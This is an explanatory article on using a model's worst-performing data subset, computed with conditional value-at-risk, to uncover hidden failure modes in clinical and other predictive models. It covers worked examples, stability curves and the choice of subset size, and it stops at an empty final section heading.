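# Using a model's worst-performing data subset to discover its failure modes

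## What does an average performance figure leave out?

The worst-performing subset of a dataset is the part, of a size the evaluator chooses, on which a predictive model has the highest expected error. Evaluators look for this subset to discover the model's failure modes, which are the kinds of cases it handles badly even though its overall score is good. Much of this work comes from medicine, where a model may read X-rays or warn that a patient is getting worse, and where these kinds of cases often correspond to kinds of patients.

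A predictive model is a program that has learned from past cases to guess something about a new one, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. To test it, evaluators run it on an evaluation dataset, a set of cases with known answers that were not used in training. The loss on each case measures how wrong the model was. In the simplest scheme, a correct classification has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1, so the average loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that. Medical studies usually also report sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the model flags, and specificity, the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Another common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and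 perfect ranking gives 1. A single value of any such measure for the whole evaluation dataset is an aggregate figure.

An average performance figure can make a model look much better than it is. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays. Its accuracy on 22,281 test images was 0.87, but its sensitivity was 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Accuracy was still high because few of the images show the condition. A sensitivity of 0.47, a specificity of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.87 imply a share of roughly 15%, so a program that always answered "no" would have had an accuracy of about 0.85.

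### The average as a weighted sum

Cases that share some characteristics form a subgroup, whether or not anyone has labelled them as one, and the subgroup's prevalence is its share of the dataset. Suppose that K subgroups divide the dataset between them without overlap. A subgroup with prevalence p and average loss L contributes p × L to the overall average, so that

overall average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_K L_K.

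A subgroup that makes up 1% of the cases can therefore add at most one percentage point to the error rate, even if the model gets every one of them wrong. The average also depends on how common each subgroup is, so a hospital with a different mix of patients will get a different average from the same model, even though the model does as well as before on each kind of patient. The same arithmetic applies to a language model's average score on a benchmark.

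*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports figures that show both effects, for a model that detects hip fractures in pelvic X-rays. The model's sensitivity was 0.981 over all 643 fractures. A radiologist labelled fractures by location, and four types account for 598 of them: 319 pertrochanteric (sensitivity 0.997), 169 subcapital (0.987), 81 cervical (0.911) and 29 subtrochanteric (0.957). The weighted average of the four is also 0.981. Cervical fractures are 14% of the 598 but about 60% of the misses. If they made up half of the 598, with the other types in their present proportions, sensitivity would fall to about 0.95 even though the model was unchanged. The radiologist also marked 38 fractures as subtle, and the model found 90% of those. If it had missed all 38, its overall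 sensitivity would still have been about 0.93.

*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written by staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, notes that sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not depend on how common the disease is. But this holds only if nothing else differs between the test cases and the clinic. A test set with the right number of fractures but too few cervical ones still gives the wrong sensitivity.

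The overall AUROC generally can't be calculated from the AUROCs within subgroups, even as a weighted sum. AUROC compares positive cases with negative ones in pairs, and in a mixed dataset many pairs contain cases from two different subgroups, which the within-subgroup AUROCs leave out. A large subgroup can still dominate the overall AUROC.

### Hidden stratification

The hip-fracture study had labels for the types of fracture. Such labels are usually missing, so the evaluator sees only the average figure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the dataset contains unlabelled subgroups on which the model performs very differently.

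Their best-known example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The team took an existing neural network for CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. Pneumothorax cases without a drain were strikingly common among those it had missed. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then labelled the test images for drains. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network's positive predictions for pneumothorax were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there was none.

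Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on treated patients. The diagnosis matters least for these patients, because a doctor has already made it. The network probably did better on them because it had learned to recognise drains, which are easy to see and correlate with the label. Some of the gap may also reflect harder images, since small untreated pneumothoraces are, according to the study, subtle enough for radiologists to miss too.

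Any way of dividing a dataset will produce some differences in accuracy by chance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested how much chance contributed on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs with 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. They trained a network on the broad classes alone and then measured its accuracy within each subclass. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 percentage points below that of its class as a whole. When they shuffled the subclass labels at random, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of the original variation came from real differences between kinds of image.

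Hidden stratification does not always occur. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial product trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays. Over 2,557 studies, its AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did no worse on patients without drains, within a margin of 0.05. The result suggests that labelling more findings in the training data helps. However, the corresponding author works for the vendor, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. The study also covered only four subgroups, all chosen beforehand.

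### Reporting by groups named in advance

The usual remedy is disaggregated reporting, in which the evaluator lists some groups and gives a separate figure for each. Petrick and colleagues describe this practice in submissions to the FDA as of 2023. Manufacturers break performance down by patient demographics such as age, sex and race, by scanner and imaging protocol, by lesion subtype or size, or by combinations of these. Some studies recruit enough patients to reach a set precision in each group, and others simply report the group figures with confidence intervals. The results mostly go into the device's labelling, but when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group, they may also affect whether the FDA finds the device safe and effective. Petrick and colleagues concede that these analyses generally require knowing in advance which groups matter.

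Evaluations often leave out even the obvious groups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices which found that information on race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of them, and on age subgroups for fewer than 19%. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard approach in medical imaging is to slice data by recorded attributes, which misses properties of the image itself that never enter the clinical record.

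Bissoto and colleagues tried to measure how much a good list of named groups misses, using an unusually well-annotated set of chest X-rays. They compared 17 named groups with 15 clusters found by an algorithm. The stronger evidence that the named groups miss something is the model's sensitivity, which was 0.10, give or take 0.10, in a cluster with many men and many patients of high body-mass index, compared with 0.48 for all men and 0.47 for all morbidly obese patients. The accuracy results are weaker evidence. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across the named groups and from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, but in the three clusters with the lowest accuracy (0.61, 0.76 and 0.77), the model made unusually many positive predictions, and the algorithm had used those predictions as an input. Accuracy in the other twelve clusters ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, which is narrower than the range for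 the named groups.

Some named groups are harder to predict than others, so a lower figure for one group does not by itself prove a fault that better training would remove. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible on every group will generally not do equally well on all of them, because the groups' data differ.

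### Why one characteristic at a time is too few

Most lists of named groups define each group by a single characteristic, such as men, women or patients over 60. Such a list can completely miss errors concentrated in a combination of characteristics. For example, suppose a model is tested on 100 young men, 100 young women, 100 old men and 100 old women, and makes 20 errors on the young men, 20 on the old women and none on the others. The error rate is 10% for men, for women, for the young and for the old, although it is 20% for young men and old women and zero for the other two groups.

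In real data, a model can perform worse on patients with a combination of characteristics than its results for each characteristic alone would suggest. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. Its AUROC over 60,998 hospital stays was 0.986. The AUROC was 0.91 for patients with sepsis, 0.89 for those with acute respiratory failure, and 0.83 for those with both. It was lowest, at 0.81, for patients with both anemia and a nonspecific lung disease, a group of 562 people who made up just under 1% of the data.

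Nine of the 13 low-performing groups in the study are combinations of characteristics, and the study concludes that analyzing characteristics one at a time would have missed them. This is literally true but slightly overstated, because one of the nine, "acute respiratory failure and no bronchitis", has an AUROC of 0.89, the same as acute respiratory failure alone. The sepsis and anemia groups are better evidence.

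The contrast is starker in face analysis. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested models that classify faces by gender. One model was 92.3% accurate overall and 86.6% accurate under strong illumination, its worst single visual condition. In the worst combination of demographic and visual characteristics, its accuracy was 65.9%. That figure matches 29 correct answers out of 44, so the group may be very small, and the lowest score among many small groups will be low partly by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain all of a drop this large.

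Reporting performance by one characteristic at a time can also misidentify the cause of a gap. Bissoto and colleagues remark that performance differences between men and women on chest X-rays often come from tubes and other support devices, which are more common in one sex. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammography, criticizes most evaluations in its field for treating race, age and imaging features as independent when they are interrelated.

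A report could also list combinations of characteristics, but the list grows fast. Subbaswamy and colleagues worked with 91 characteristics, and defining groups by at most two of them already gives 34,716 groups.

### Letting the data pick the cases

Subbaswamy's team started instead from the worst-performing subset. The evaluator supplies a list of characteristics and a subset size, say 5% of the dataset, and an algorithm selects that many cases, choosing those whose characteristics are associated with the highest average loss. The evaluator doesn't have to specify beforehand which characteristics matter or how they combine. In the hospital data, the AUROC fell from 0.986 on all stays to 0.919 on the worst 5%.

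| Report | What the evaluator must know beforehand | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate figure | The right answer for each case | How well does the model do on this mix of cases? | Whether the errors pile up in one group |
| Disaggregated figures | Also which groups matter, and which cases belong to them | How well does the model do on each of these groups? | Failures in groups that nobody listed |
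| Performance on the worst-performing subset | Also the characteristics by which cases may differ, and a subset size | How low does performance go on the worst part of the data? | Which group is failing, without further analysis; failures that the chosen characteristics do not track |

The third kind of report requires less foresight than the second, but it needs the same records. If no one has noted which patients have a chest drain, and nothing else in the record indicates it, the algorithm cannot sort patients by it. The selected cases are also likely to be a mixture of several groups, so a poor score on them is a reason to look further but doesn't identify which group the model fails on. All three reports cover only the evaluation dataset. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that does very badly on patients with HIV/AIDS. If the dataset contains few or no such patients,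 their method will not discover the failure.

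## What is a model's worst-performing subset?

The evaluator chooses the subset's size, called the subset fraction, α, and a list of characteristics, called the subgroup-defining features, W. W can include the model's inputs, characteristics the model never receives, and even the correct answers. The worst-performing subset is the one with the highest expected loss among all subsets of size α that a rule could select using W alone.

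A rule of this kind has no basis for separating two cases with the same values of W. If W consists of age and sex, the rule can select women over 80, but it can't select only those women over 80 whom the model misdiagnosed. What counts for the selection is therefore the average loss of all cases that share the same values of W. This average is the conditional expected loss, μ(W):

μ(W) = E[loss | W]

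Here E is the average over the population the dataset represents, and the vertical bar means "given". Evaluators never observe μ(W) directly, so they have to estimate it from the losses on individual cases.

Subbaswamy and colleagues consider every set S of values of W, such as "women over 80 and men over 85", that covers a fraction α of the cases. They define the worst-performing subset as the cases in whichever S has the highest average loss, E[loss | W ∈ S]. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, also allow sets that cover more than α of the cases. This doesn't change the maximum, because extending the subset beyond the worst α only adds cases with an equal or lower expected loss. The average loss on the worst-performing subset is therefore the highest of any group that W can define and that makes up at least α of the population,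 though smaller groups can have a higher average loss.

### An example with four groups

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease in 10,000 patients, and W records whether each patient is over 65 and whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test. These two features define four groups.

| Group | Patients | Cases | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over 65, tested | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| B | 65 or under, tested | 600 | 20% | 120 |
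| C | Over 65, not tested | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |
| D | 65 or under, not tested | 6,000 | 2% | 120 |

The model makes 550 errors, so its overall error rate is 5.5%. Each diagnosis has a loss of 0 or 1, so each patient's conditional expected loss is the error rate of the patient's group. The worst 5% of the dataset consists of all 400 cases in A and 100 from B, which has the next-highest error rate. These 500 cases contain 160 + 20 = 180 expected errors, a rate of 36%. Larger subsets add the remaining cases in order of error rate, highest first.

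| Subset fraction α | Cases in the subset | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A and 100 from B | 180 | 36% |
| 10% | A and B | 280 | 28% |
| 20% | A, B and 1,000 from C | 330 | 16.5% |
| 50% | A, B, C and 1,000 from D | 450 | 9% |
| 100% | All | 550 | 5.5% |

In this example, the 36% ceiling on the error rate applies only to groups that can be defined by age and testing and that make up at least 5% of the patients. Group A has an error rate of 40%, but it makes up only 4% of them.

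The worst-performing subset is always the top of this ranking, because replacing a case with one that has a higher μ(W) raises the expected number of errors and keeps the size the same. Suppose that a subset of 500 contained 50 cases from C and left out 50 from B. Swapping them would raise the expected number of errors among those 50 from 2.5 to 10. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, derive the general rule that the worst-performing subset includes every case whose μ(W) is above a cut-off, η, and excludes every case below it.

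All 600 cases in B are tied at the cut-off because they have the same expected loss, but the worst 5% has room for only 100 of them. Strictly speaking, the search over sets of values has no solution here, since no combination of whole groups adds up to 5%. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria avoid the problem by allowing a rule to admit part of a tied group. In practice, they break the ties by adding a tiny random number to each estimated loss, and they prove that this changes the worst-case loss by no more than the largest number added. The patients from B who enter the subset are therefore chosen at random, but the expected error rate is 36% whichever ones are chosen.

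### The tail-average formula

Li and colleagues give a formula for the average loss on the worst-performing subset, here written R:

R = η + (1/α) × E[(μ(W) − η)₊]

The cut-off η is the (1 − α)-quantile of μ(W), the value at which the worst fraction α begins. The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative difference counts as zero, so cases below the cut-off add nothing. Every case in the subset has an expected loss of at least η, and the second term adds the average amount by which the subset's expected losses exceed η. The formula divides by α because E averages over the whole dataset and the subset is only a fraction α of it.

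In the example with α = 0.05, the cut-off falls in group B, so η = 0.20. Only group A lies above η, by 0.20, and it makes up 0.04 of the cases. The average excess over all cases is therefore 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008, and dividing by 0.05 gives 0.16. Adding η gives R = 0.36, the same 36% as before.

The evaluator doesn't need to know the cut-off η beforehand, because the correct value minimizes the right-hand side. Using group C's error rate, η = 0.05, gives 0.51, and using group A's, η = 0.40, gives 0.40, both larger than 0.36.

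The formula comes from finance, where it measures the risk of an investment portfolio. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to choose portfolios whose worst losses are small on average. An older measure, value-at-risk, is the cut-off η, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only in the worst fraction α of outcomes. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called mean shortfall or tail value-at-risk, is the average loss in those worst outcomes. In the medical example, the value-at-risk at 5% is an error rate of 20% and the CVaR is 36%. If the error rate in group A rose from 40% to 90%, the value-at-risk would still be 20%, while the CVaR would rise to 76%. An evaluator looking for failing groups needs a measure that responds to such a change.

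In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) extended the theory to losses from finite samples and scenarios, where many outcomes can have the same loss, as the patients in group B do. They also point out that CVaR is coherent, meaning it satisfies four conditions for a sensible measure of risk. One condition, which matters directly for comparing models, is that if one model has at least as high an expected loss as another on every kind of case, its CVaR must be at least as high too.

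*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives an equivalent description for groups fixed in advance. It reweights the groups, letting each group's share of the data rise to at most 1/α times its original value. The worst-case loss is the highest average loss that any such reweighting can produce. With α = 5%, a share can grow at most 20-fold, and group A reaches this limit, going from 4% of the dataset to 80% of the subset.

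### Expected loss and observed loss

Ranking cases by their observed loss works badly for discovering failing groups. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), for example, applies the CVaR formula to the individual losses of a fixed model, without first averaging over similar cases. Ranked this way, the worst 5% of the 10,000 patients consists of 500 wrong diagnoses, so its error rate is 100%. Any model that makes at least 500 errors would get the same score, even one that errs on 5.5% of the patients in each of the four groups and so has no failing group. Ranked by conditional expected loss, the worst 5% has an error rate of 36% for the first model and 5.5% for the second.

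The cases are also less informative. The model's 550 errors come from all four groups, and a random 500 of them would include about 145 from A, 109 from B, 136 from C and 109 from D. Group C's error rate is an eighth of group A's, but it supplies almost as many errors because it has many more patients. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) explains that a tail of individual losses does not distinguish high losses scattered over many kinds of case from high losses concentrated on one kind that the model consistently gets wrong.

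Random noise causes the same problem when the loss is continuous. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) illustrates this with simulated data in which a model predicts a number y from a number x. In 15% of cases, x is negative and y is x without its minus sign. In the other 85%, x is positive and y is x plus random noise. The model is a straight line through the origin, so it can't fit both groups. The line with the lowest average error follows the majority. Its average error is 1 on the minority, where it predicts a negative number but the answer is positive, and about 0.80 on the majority, where all of the error comes from noise.

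For this line, about three-quarters of the worst 15% by observed error come from the majority, because their noise happened to be large. The average error in that subset is about 1.9. Ranking by the expected error at each value of x raises the minority's share of the subset to about 60% and lowers the average error to about 1.2. The lower figure is the better guide to how badly the model does on a kind of case. Duchi and colleagues show that the figure based on observed error is always higher unless the inputs fully determine the correct answer.

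Reviewing individual errors can still be worthwhile. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the problem with missing chest drains this way, before they had labels for drains. But the review needed an expert who could see what the mistakes had in common.

### Choosing the features

The same model can have very different worst-performing subsets depending on W. In the four-group example, suppose W contains only age. The patients over 65 are groups A and C, with 310 errors in 3,400 cases, so the worst 5% has an error rate of about 9%. The rate is 28% if W contains only whether a doctor ordered the test, and 36% if W contains both features. Adding a feature to W makes new subsets available and removes none, so it can't lower the true worst-case loss.

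Variables left out of W keep their usual distribution among cases with the same values of W. Subbaswamy and colleagues give an example in which W consists of age, race and sex. A subset might then include Black men under 30, but they would have the same mix of other illnesses as Black men under 30 in the full dataset. If the evaluator adds illnesses to W, the subset could contain only those Black men under 30 who have sickle cell disease or type 1 diabetes.

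A broad W therefore suits an evaluator who has little idea where the model might fail. Li and colleagues took this approach with models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. They first looked at age and race, and found that the models' errors varied much more across combinations of the two than across either alone. They then put all of the models' inputs into W, including genetic markers and medical history, which they described as an extra conservative choice. They suggest setting the subset fraction α to the size of a known small group that the model should work well for. The smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up about 5% of the data, and at α = 5% the loss was up to six times the average. All four types of model deteriorated sharply, including linear regression, which did about as well as the more complex ones.

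A narrow W makes sense when only some differences between populations are realistic or relevant. Duchi and colleagues give the example of image collections that come mostly from western Europe and the United States. Someone who wants a model to work equally well in other countries can define the subset by location alone. If W also included every visual property of the images, the worst-performing subset might consist mostly of blurred photographs from all countries, which would be a real weakness of the model but unrelated to location.

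The most severe choice is to include the label, the correct answer for each case, in W. The cardiomegaly model of Bissoto and colleagues has an overall error rate of 13%. If W contains only the label and α is 15%, roughly the share of enlarged hearts, the worst-performing subset is the images with enlarged hearts, and the model's error rate on them is 53%. The error rate can be this high because including the label allows the disease itself to become more common in the subset.

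When W combines the label with other features, the subset can also concentrate on cases whose outcome is unusual for their characteristics, such as patients who deteriorated although their records looked normal. Even the best possible model would get many of these wrong, because its inputs don't distinguish them from patients who stayed well. If W contains the label and all of the inputs, it fixes both the model's prediction and the correct answer, so μ(W) equals the observed loss and the method reduces to ranking individual errors.

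Li and colleagues tested the effect of including the label in W, using models that classify satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. At first W contained only information about each image, such as its location and cloud cover. When they added the correct land-use category, performance on the worst-performing subsets became significantly worse. This is unsurprising, since some categories are much harder to recognise than others. The harsher test is appropriate if the mix of land uses is likely to change when the model is used. But a subset defined by its label is of limited use as a warning, because the user doesn't know the label when the model makes its prediction.

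### Keeping some variables fixed

Sometimes we want to know how a model would perform if one part of the data changed and the rest stayed the same. For example, a hospital might want to know how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered a blood test more often for the same kinds of patients. The ordinary worst-performing subset doesn't measure this. In the four-group example, everyone in the worst 5% was tested, but 80% of them are over 65, compared with 34% of the full dataset, so the subset's 36% error rate reflects both an older population and more testing.

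Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria solve this by dividing the variables into three kinds. The evaluator chooses immutable variables, Z, whose distribution has to stay the same, and mutable variables, W, whose distribution may change among cases with the same Z. Everything else follows from these two as it does in the original data. In symbols, the distribution of the data is the product

P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(all other variables | W, Z),

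and only the middle factor may change. The worst-performing subset is now the one that maximises

(1/α) × E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)], subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = α for every value of Z.

The function h is 1 for a case in the subset and 0 for a case outside it, or a fraction where there are ties. The expected loss μ now depends on both kinds of variable. The condition on the right requires the subset to contain the same fraction α of the cases at every value of Z, which keeps the distribution of Z unchanged. The evaluator therefore ranks cases separately within each value of Z, and each value has its own cut-off.

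In the example, with age fixed and testing allowed to change, a 5% subset must contain 5% of the older patients and 5% of the younger ones. The worst such subset has 170 patients over 65, all from group A, and 330 younger patients, all from group B. Their expected errors are 68 and 66, so the error rate is 26.8%. Everyone in the subset has had the test, as in the ordinary worst 5%, but the age mix matches the full dataset. The rate is lower than 36% because the subset can no longer include a disproportionate number of older patients.

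Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria found a similar difference in a real diagnostic model. When they let the distribution of every patient feature change, the ages of the 60% of patients on whom the model performed worst differed substantially from those in the full dataset. When they let only the ordering of tests change, the age distribution stayed the same. In their main experiments, on models that diagnose sepsis, they held demographics and the presence of sepsis fixed. The label therefore helped determine which patients entered the subset, but sepsis could not be more common there than in the full dataset.

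An evaluator can use the result to predict the effect of a change in doctors' testing practice only if Z includes enough of the information that influences both the decision to order a test and the patient's other data. Suppose that doctors in the example order the test mainly for patients who look very ill, and that very ill patients are harder to diagnose. The high error rates in groups A and B could then come from the severity of the illness. Testing everyone would add many healthier patients to those groups, and the error rate could stay well below 26.8%. To find out whether severity explains the errors, the evaluator would need to record how ill each patient looked and include that in Z.

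## How does the subset show which groups would lower performance if they became more common?

An evaluator can treat the worst-performing subset as a sample from a population with the same kinds of case in different proportions. In the four-group example, the worst 5% resembles the patients of an imaginary clinic where everyone has had the blood test and 80% are over 65. The model's error rate there would be 36%. Comparing the clinic's mix of patients with the full dataset's gives a first idea of which groups would have to become more common for performance to fall that far.

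Duchi and colleagues write the full population P as a mixture of two others:

P = αQ₀ + (1 − α)Q₁

Q₀ is a subpopulation that makes up a share α of the whole population P, and Q₁ is everyone else. The worst-performing subset corresponds to the Q₀ with the highest expected loss. Q₀ and P differ only in how common each value of W is. Cases with the same W behave alike in both, so the error rate in group A is 40% at the imaginary clinic too.

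The shift in prevalence is the difference between a group's share of the full dataset and its share of the worst-performing subset, and it involves no change in the population. In drift detection, by contrast, someone monitors a deployed model and checks for such a change by comparing recent cases with older ones. The worst-performing subset comes from a single dataset, and an evaluator can find it before anyone uses the model.

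A real population with the clinic's mix of patients would have the same error rate only if the model did as well on each kind of case there as it does in the dataset. Duchi and colleagues consider this reasonable when people labeled the data by looking at the model's inputs, but doubtful when a model predicts, say, whether offenders will reoffend. People who committed the same type of crime may reoffend at different rates in different groups because of unrecorded differences in income or location. The new population also has to consist of cases like those in the dataset. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria point out that data from an emergency department, for example, can't reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care.

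### The limit on enrichment

A subgroup's enrichment is its prevalence in the subset divided by its prevalence in the full dataset. Suppose the dataset has N cases, the subset has αN cases, and a subgroup has prevalence p in the dataset. If the subset includes a fraction s of the subgroup, the subgroup supplies s × pN of the subset's cases, so its prevalence in the subset is sp/α and its enrichment is s/α. Since s can't exceed 1, the subgroup's prevalence in the subset can't exceed p/α, or 100% if p/α is larger.

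In an illustration from Subbaswamy and colleagues, Black girls under 18 are 8% of the patients in a dataset and 60% of the worst-performing 10%. They could make up at most 80% of that subset (8/10). Their enrichment is 7.5 (60/8), out of a possible 10. The subset contains three-quarters of these girls but only about 4% of all other patients.

A group's enrichment can't exceed 1/α, which is 20 at α = 5%, and the limit is lower for common groups. A group that makes up half of the patients can have an enrichment of at most 2, however badly the model does on it. The same enrichment would be a weak result for a group that makes up 1% of the patients.

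### How the mix changes with the subset's size

The four groups make up the following shares of the worst-performing subset.

| Subset fraction α | A (40% error rate) | B (20%) | C (5%) | D (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 6% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 8% | 12% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 4% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

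Group A's share is at its limit, p/α, in every row. Group B's share rises from 6% to 60% as the subset shrinks to a tenth of the dataset, because the subset is losing patients from C and D. As it shrinks further, it loses patients from B, which has the lowest error rate of the remaining groups, and at 4% of the dataset it contains none of them. An evaluator who looked only at the worst 4% would miss group B, although its error rate is almost four times the average, so evaluators need to inspect several values of α.

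Enrichment alone doesn't show that a group would lower performance if it became more common. Group C makes up 30% of the dataset and 50% of the worst 20%, yet its error rate of 5% is slightly below the overall 5.5%. Its patients are in the subset because groups A and B can fill only half of it.

To find out whether a group would lower performance if it became more common, the evaluator has to compare the group's average loss, L, with the average loss of everyone else, L_rest. If the group's prevalence rises from p to p′ and all other groups shrink in proportion, the overall average loss changes by

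(p′ − p) × (L − L_rest).

For group C, L is 5% and L_rest is 5.7%. Doubling group C from 30% to 60% of the patients would therefore reduce the overall error rate from 5.5% to about 5.3%.

The subset can also differ from the full dataset in how two characteristics are correlated. In the sepsis study by Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, the correlation between having sepsis and being tested was weaker in smaller subsets. They concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients widely than at those that test selectively.

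### Reading a stability curve

A stability curve plots performance on the worst-performing subset against α. At α = 100%, it shows performance on the whole dataset. As α gets smaller, the average loss never falls. Other measures, such as the AUROC, usually get worse too, but not necessarily at every step, because the method selects cases by their expected loss.

The three models below all have an overall error rate of 5.5%. The first has this error rate on every kind of patient. The second has an error rate of 8% on one half of the patients and 3% on the other half. The third is the model from the four-group example.

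| Subset fraction α | Same error rate for everyone | 8% on one half, 3% on the other | Four-group example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 8% | 9% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 8% | 16.5% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 8% | 36% |

The second model's performance falls slowly and then levels off, because it is moderately worse on a very large group. The third model's performance falls steeply at small values of α, because a tenth of the patients account for half of its errors. The warfarin models also had steep curves, with loss on the worst 5% of patients up to six times the average.

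Subbaswamy and colleagues interpret a nearly flat curve as a sign that the chosen features define no detectable group on which the model underperforms. This conclusion applies only to groups that those features can define. If W contained only the day of the week each patient arrived, and errors were equally common on all days, the third model's curve would also be flat.

A falling curve is evidence of failing groups even when no one can describe them. Subbaswamy and colleagues mention this as an advantage over methods that search directly for groups with short definitions, since those definitions may not fit the groups that are failing.

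Stability curves can also distinguish models with similar average performance. Li and colleagues compared two classifiers of satellite images. One was built on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, and the other was ResNet-18, a standard image network. Their accuracies were 47% and 48%, and both had an average loss of 2.84. On the worst 10% of images, the loss was 3.47 for the CLIP-based model and 5.05 for ResNet-18.

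### Choosing the subset size from a performance limit

Evaluators may find it hard to choose α but easy to say what performance is unacceptable. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest setting a minimum performance and finding the largest subset on which the model falls below it. The minimum can come from a known tolerance, published results, the standard of care or, as in their hospital study, an existing model's performance.

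Suppose the highest acceptable error rate in the four-group example is 15%. The curve reaches this level at α = 23%, where the subset has 2,300 patients and 345 expected errors. It contains all of A and B and 1,300 patients from C. Choosing the largest failing subset gives the evaluator the most cases to study, but more than half of these patients come from C, where the model does slightly better than average.

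If there is no agreed minimum, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest choosing the value of α with the largest effect size. The effect size is the difference between the average loss inside and outside the subset, divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much losses vary within the two parts. In the example, it is largest at α = 4%, where the subset is exactly group A. This rule shows the worst group clearly but leaves out B, so it's still worth looking at larger subsets.

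A fixed minimum doesn't account for cases that are hard for any method. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria therefore also tested qSOFA, a simple score that hospitals commonly use to detect deteriorating patients, on the sepsis model's worst-performing subsets. The model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every subset size. This is a demanding test of the model because the subsets consist of the patients who are hardest for it, who may not be the hardest for qSOFA.

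Li and colleagues define α* as the smallest subset fraction for which the worst-case loss is acceptable, and use it as a certificate of robustness. Any group that W can define has an acceptable average loss if it makes up at least α* of the population, because its average loss can't exceed that of the worst-performing subset. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that this bound holds for any distribution of losses, including one with ties.

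A small α* is good because the guarantee then extends to small groups. If α* is large, the model can fail even on a group that includes much of the population. In the example, α* is 23%, so the certificate doesn't cover group A, which makes up only 4% of the patients. But the model doesn't necessarily fail on every group smaller than 23%.

The certificate also depends on W. If W contains only age, the worst-case error rate never exceeds about 9%, so the model meets the 15% limit at every subset size. But it still makes errors on 40% of group A. Anyone who reports α* should therefore also report W.

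In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) also start from an acceptable level of performance and look for the smallest change in the population that would push performance below it. They argue that analysts can judge a tolerable loss from past data and experience, but have little basis for choosing a plausible size of shift. They compare this approach to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which was credible partly because an unrecorded cause would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain it away.

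One way to measure the size of a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Under this measure, the smallest shift that produces a given average loss weights each case in proportion to exp(λ × expected loss), where λ grows with the loss required. This makes hard cases more common without removing the easy ones. In the four-group example, the smallest shift that produces a 15% error rate gives a population that is 27% A, 12% B, 23% C and 38% D. The worst-performing 23% of patients has the same error rate, but is 17% A, 26% B and 57% C, with no patients from D. The groups that appear responsible for a given fall in performance therefore depend partly on how the evaluator measures the size of a shift.

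*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to corrupted data, so the smallest damaging change can alter the cases themselves as well as their proportions.

### Traits that accompany a failing group

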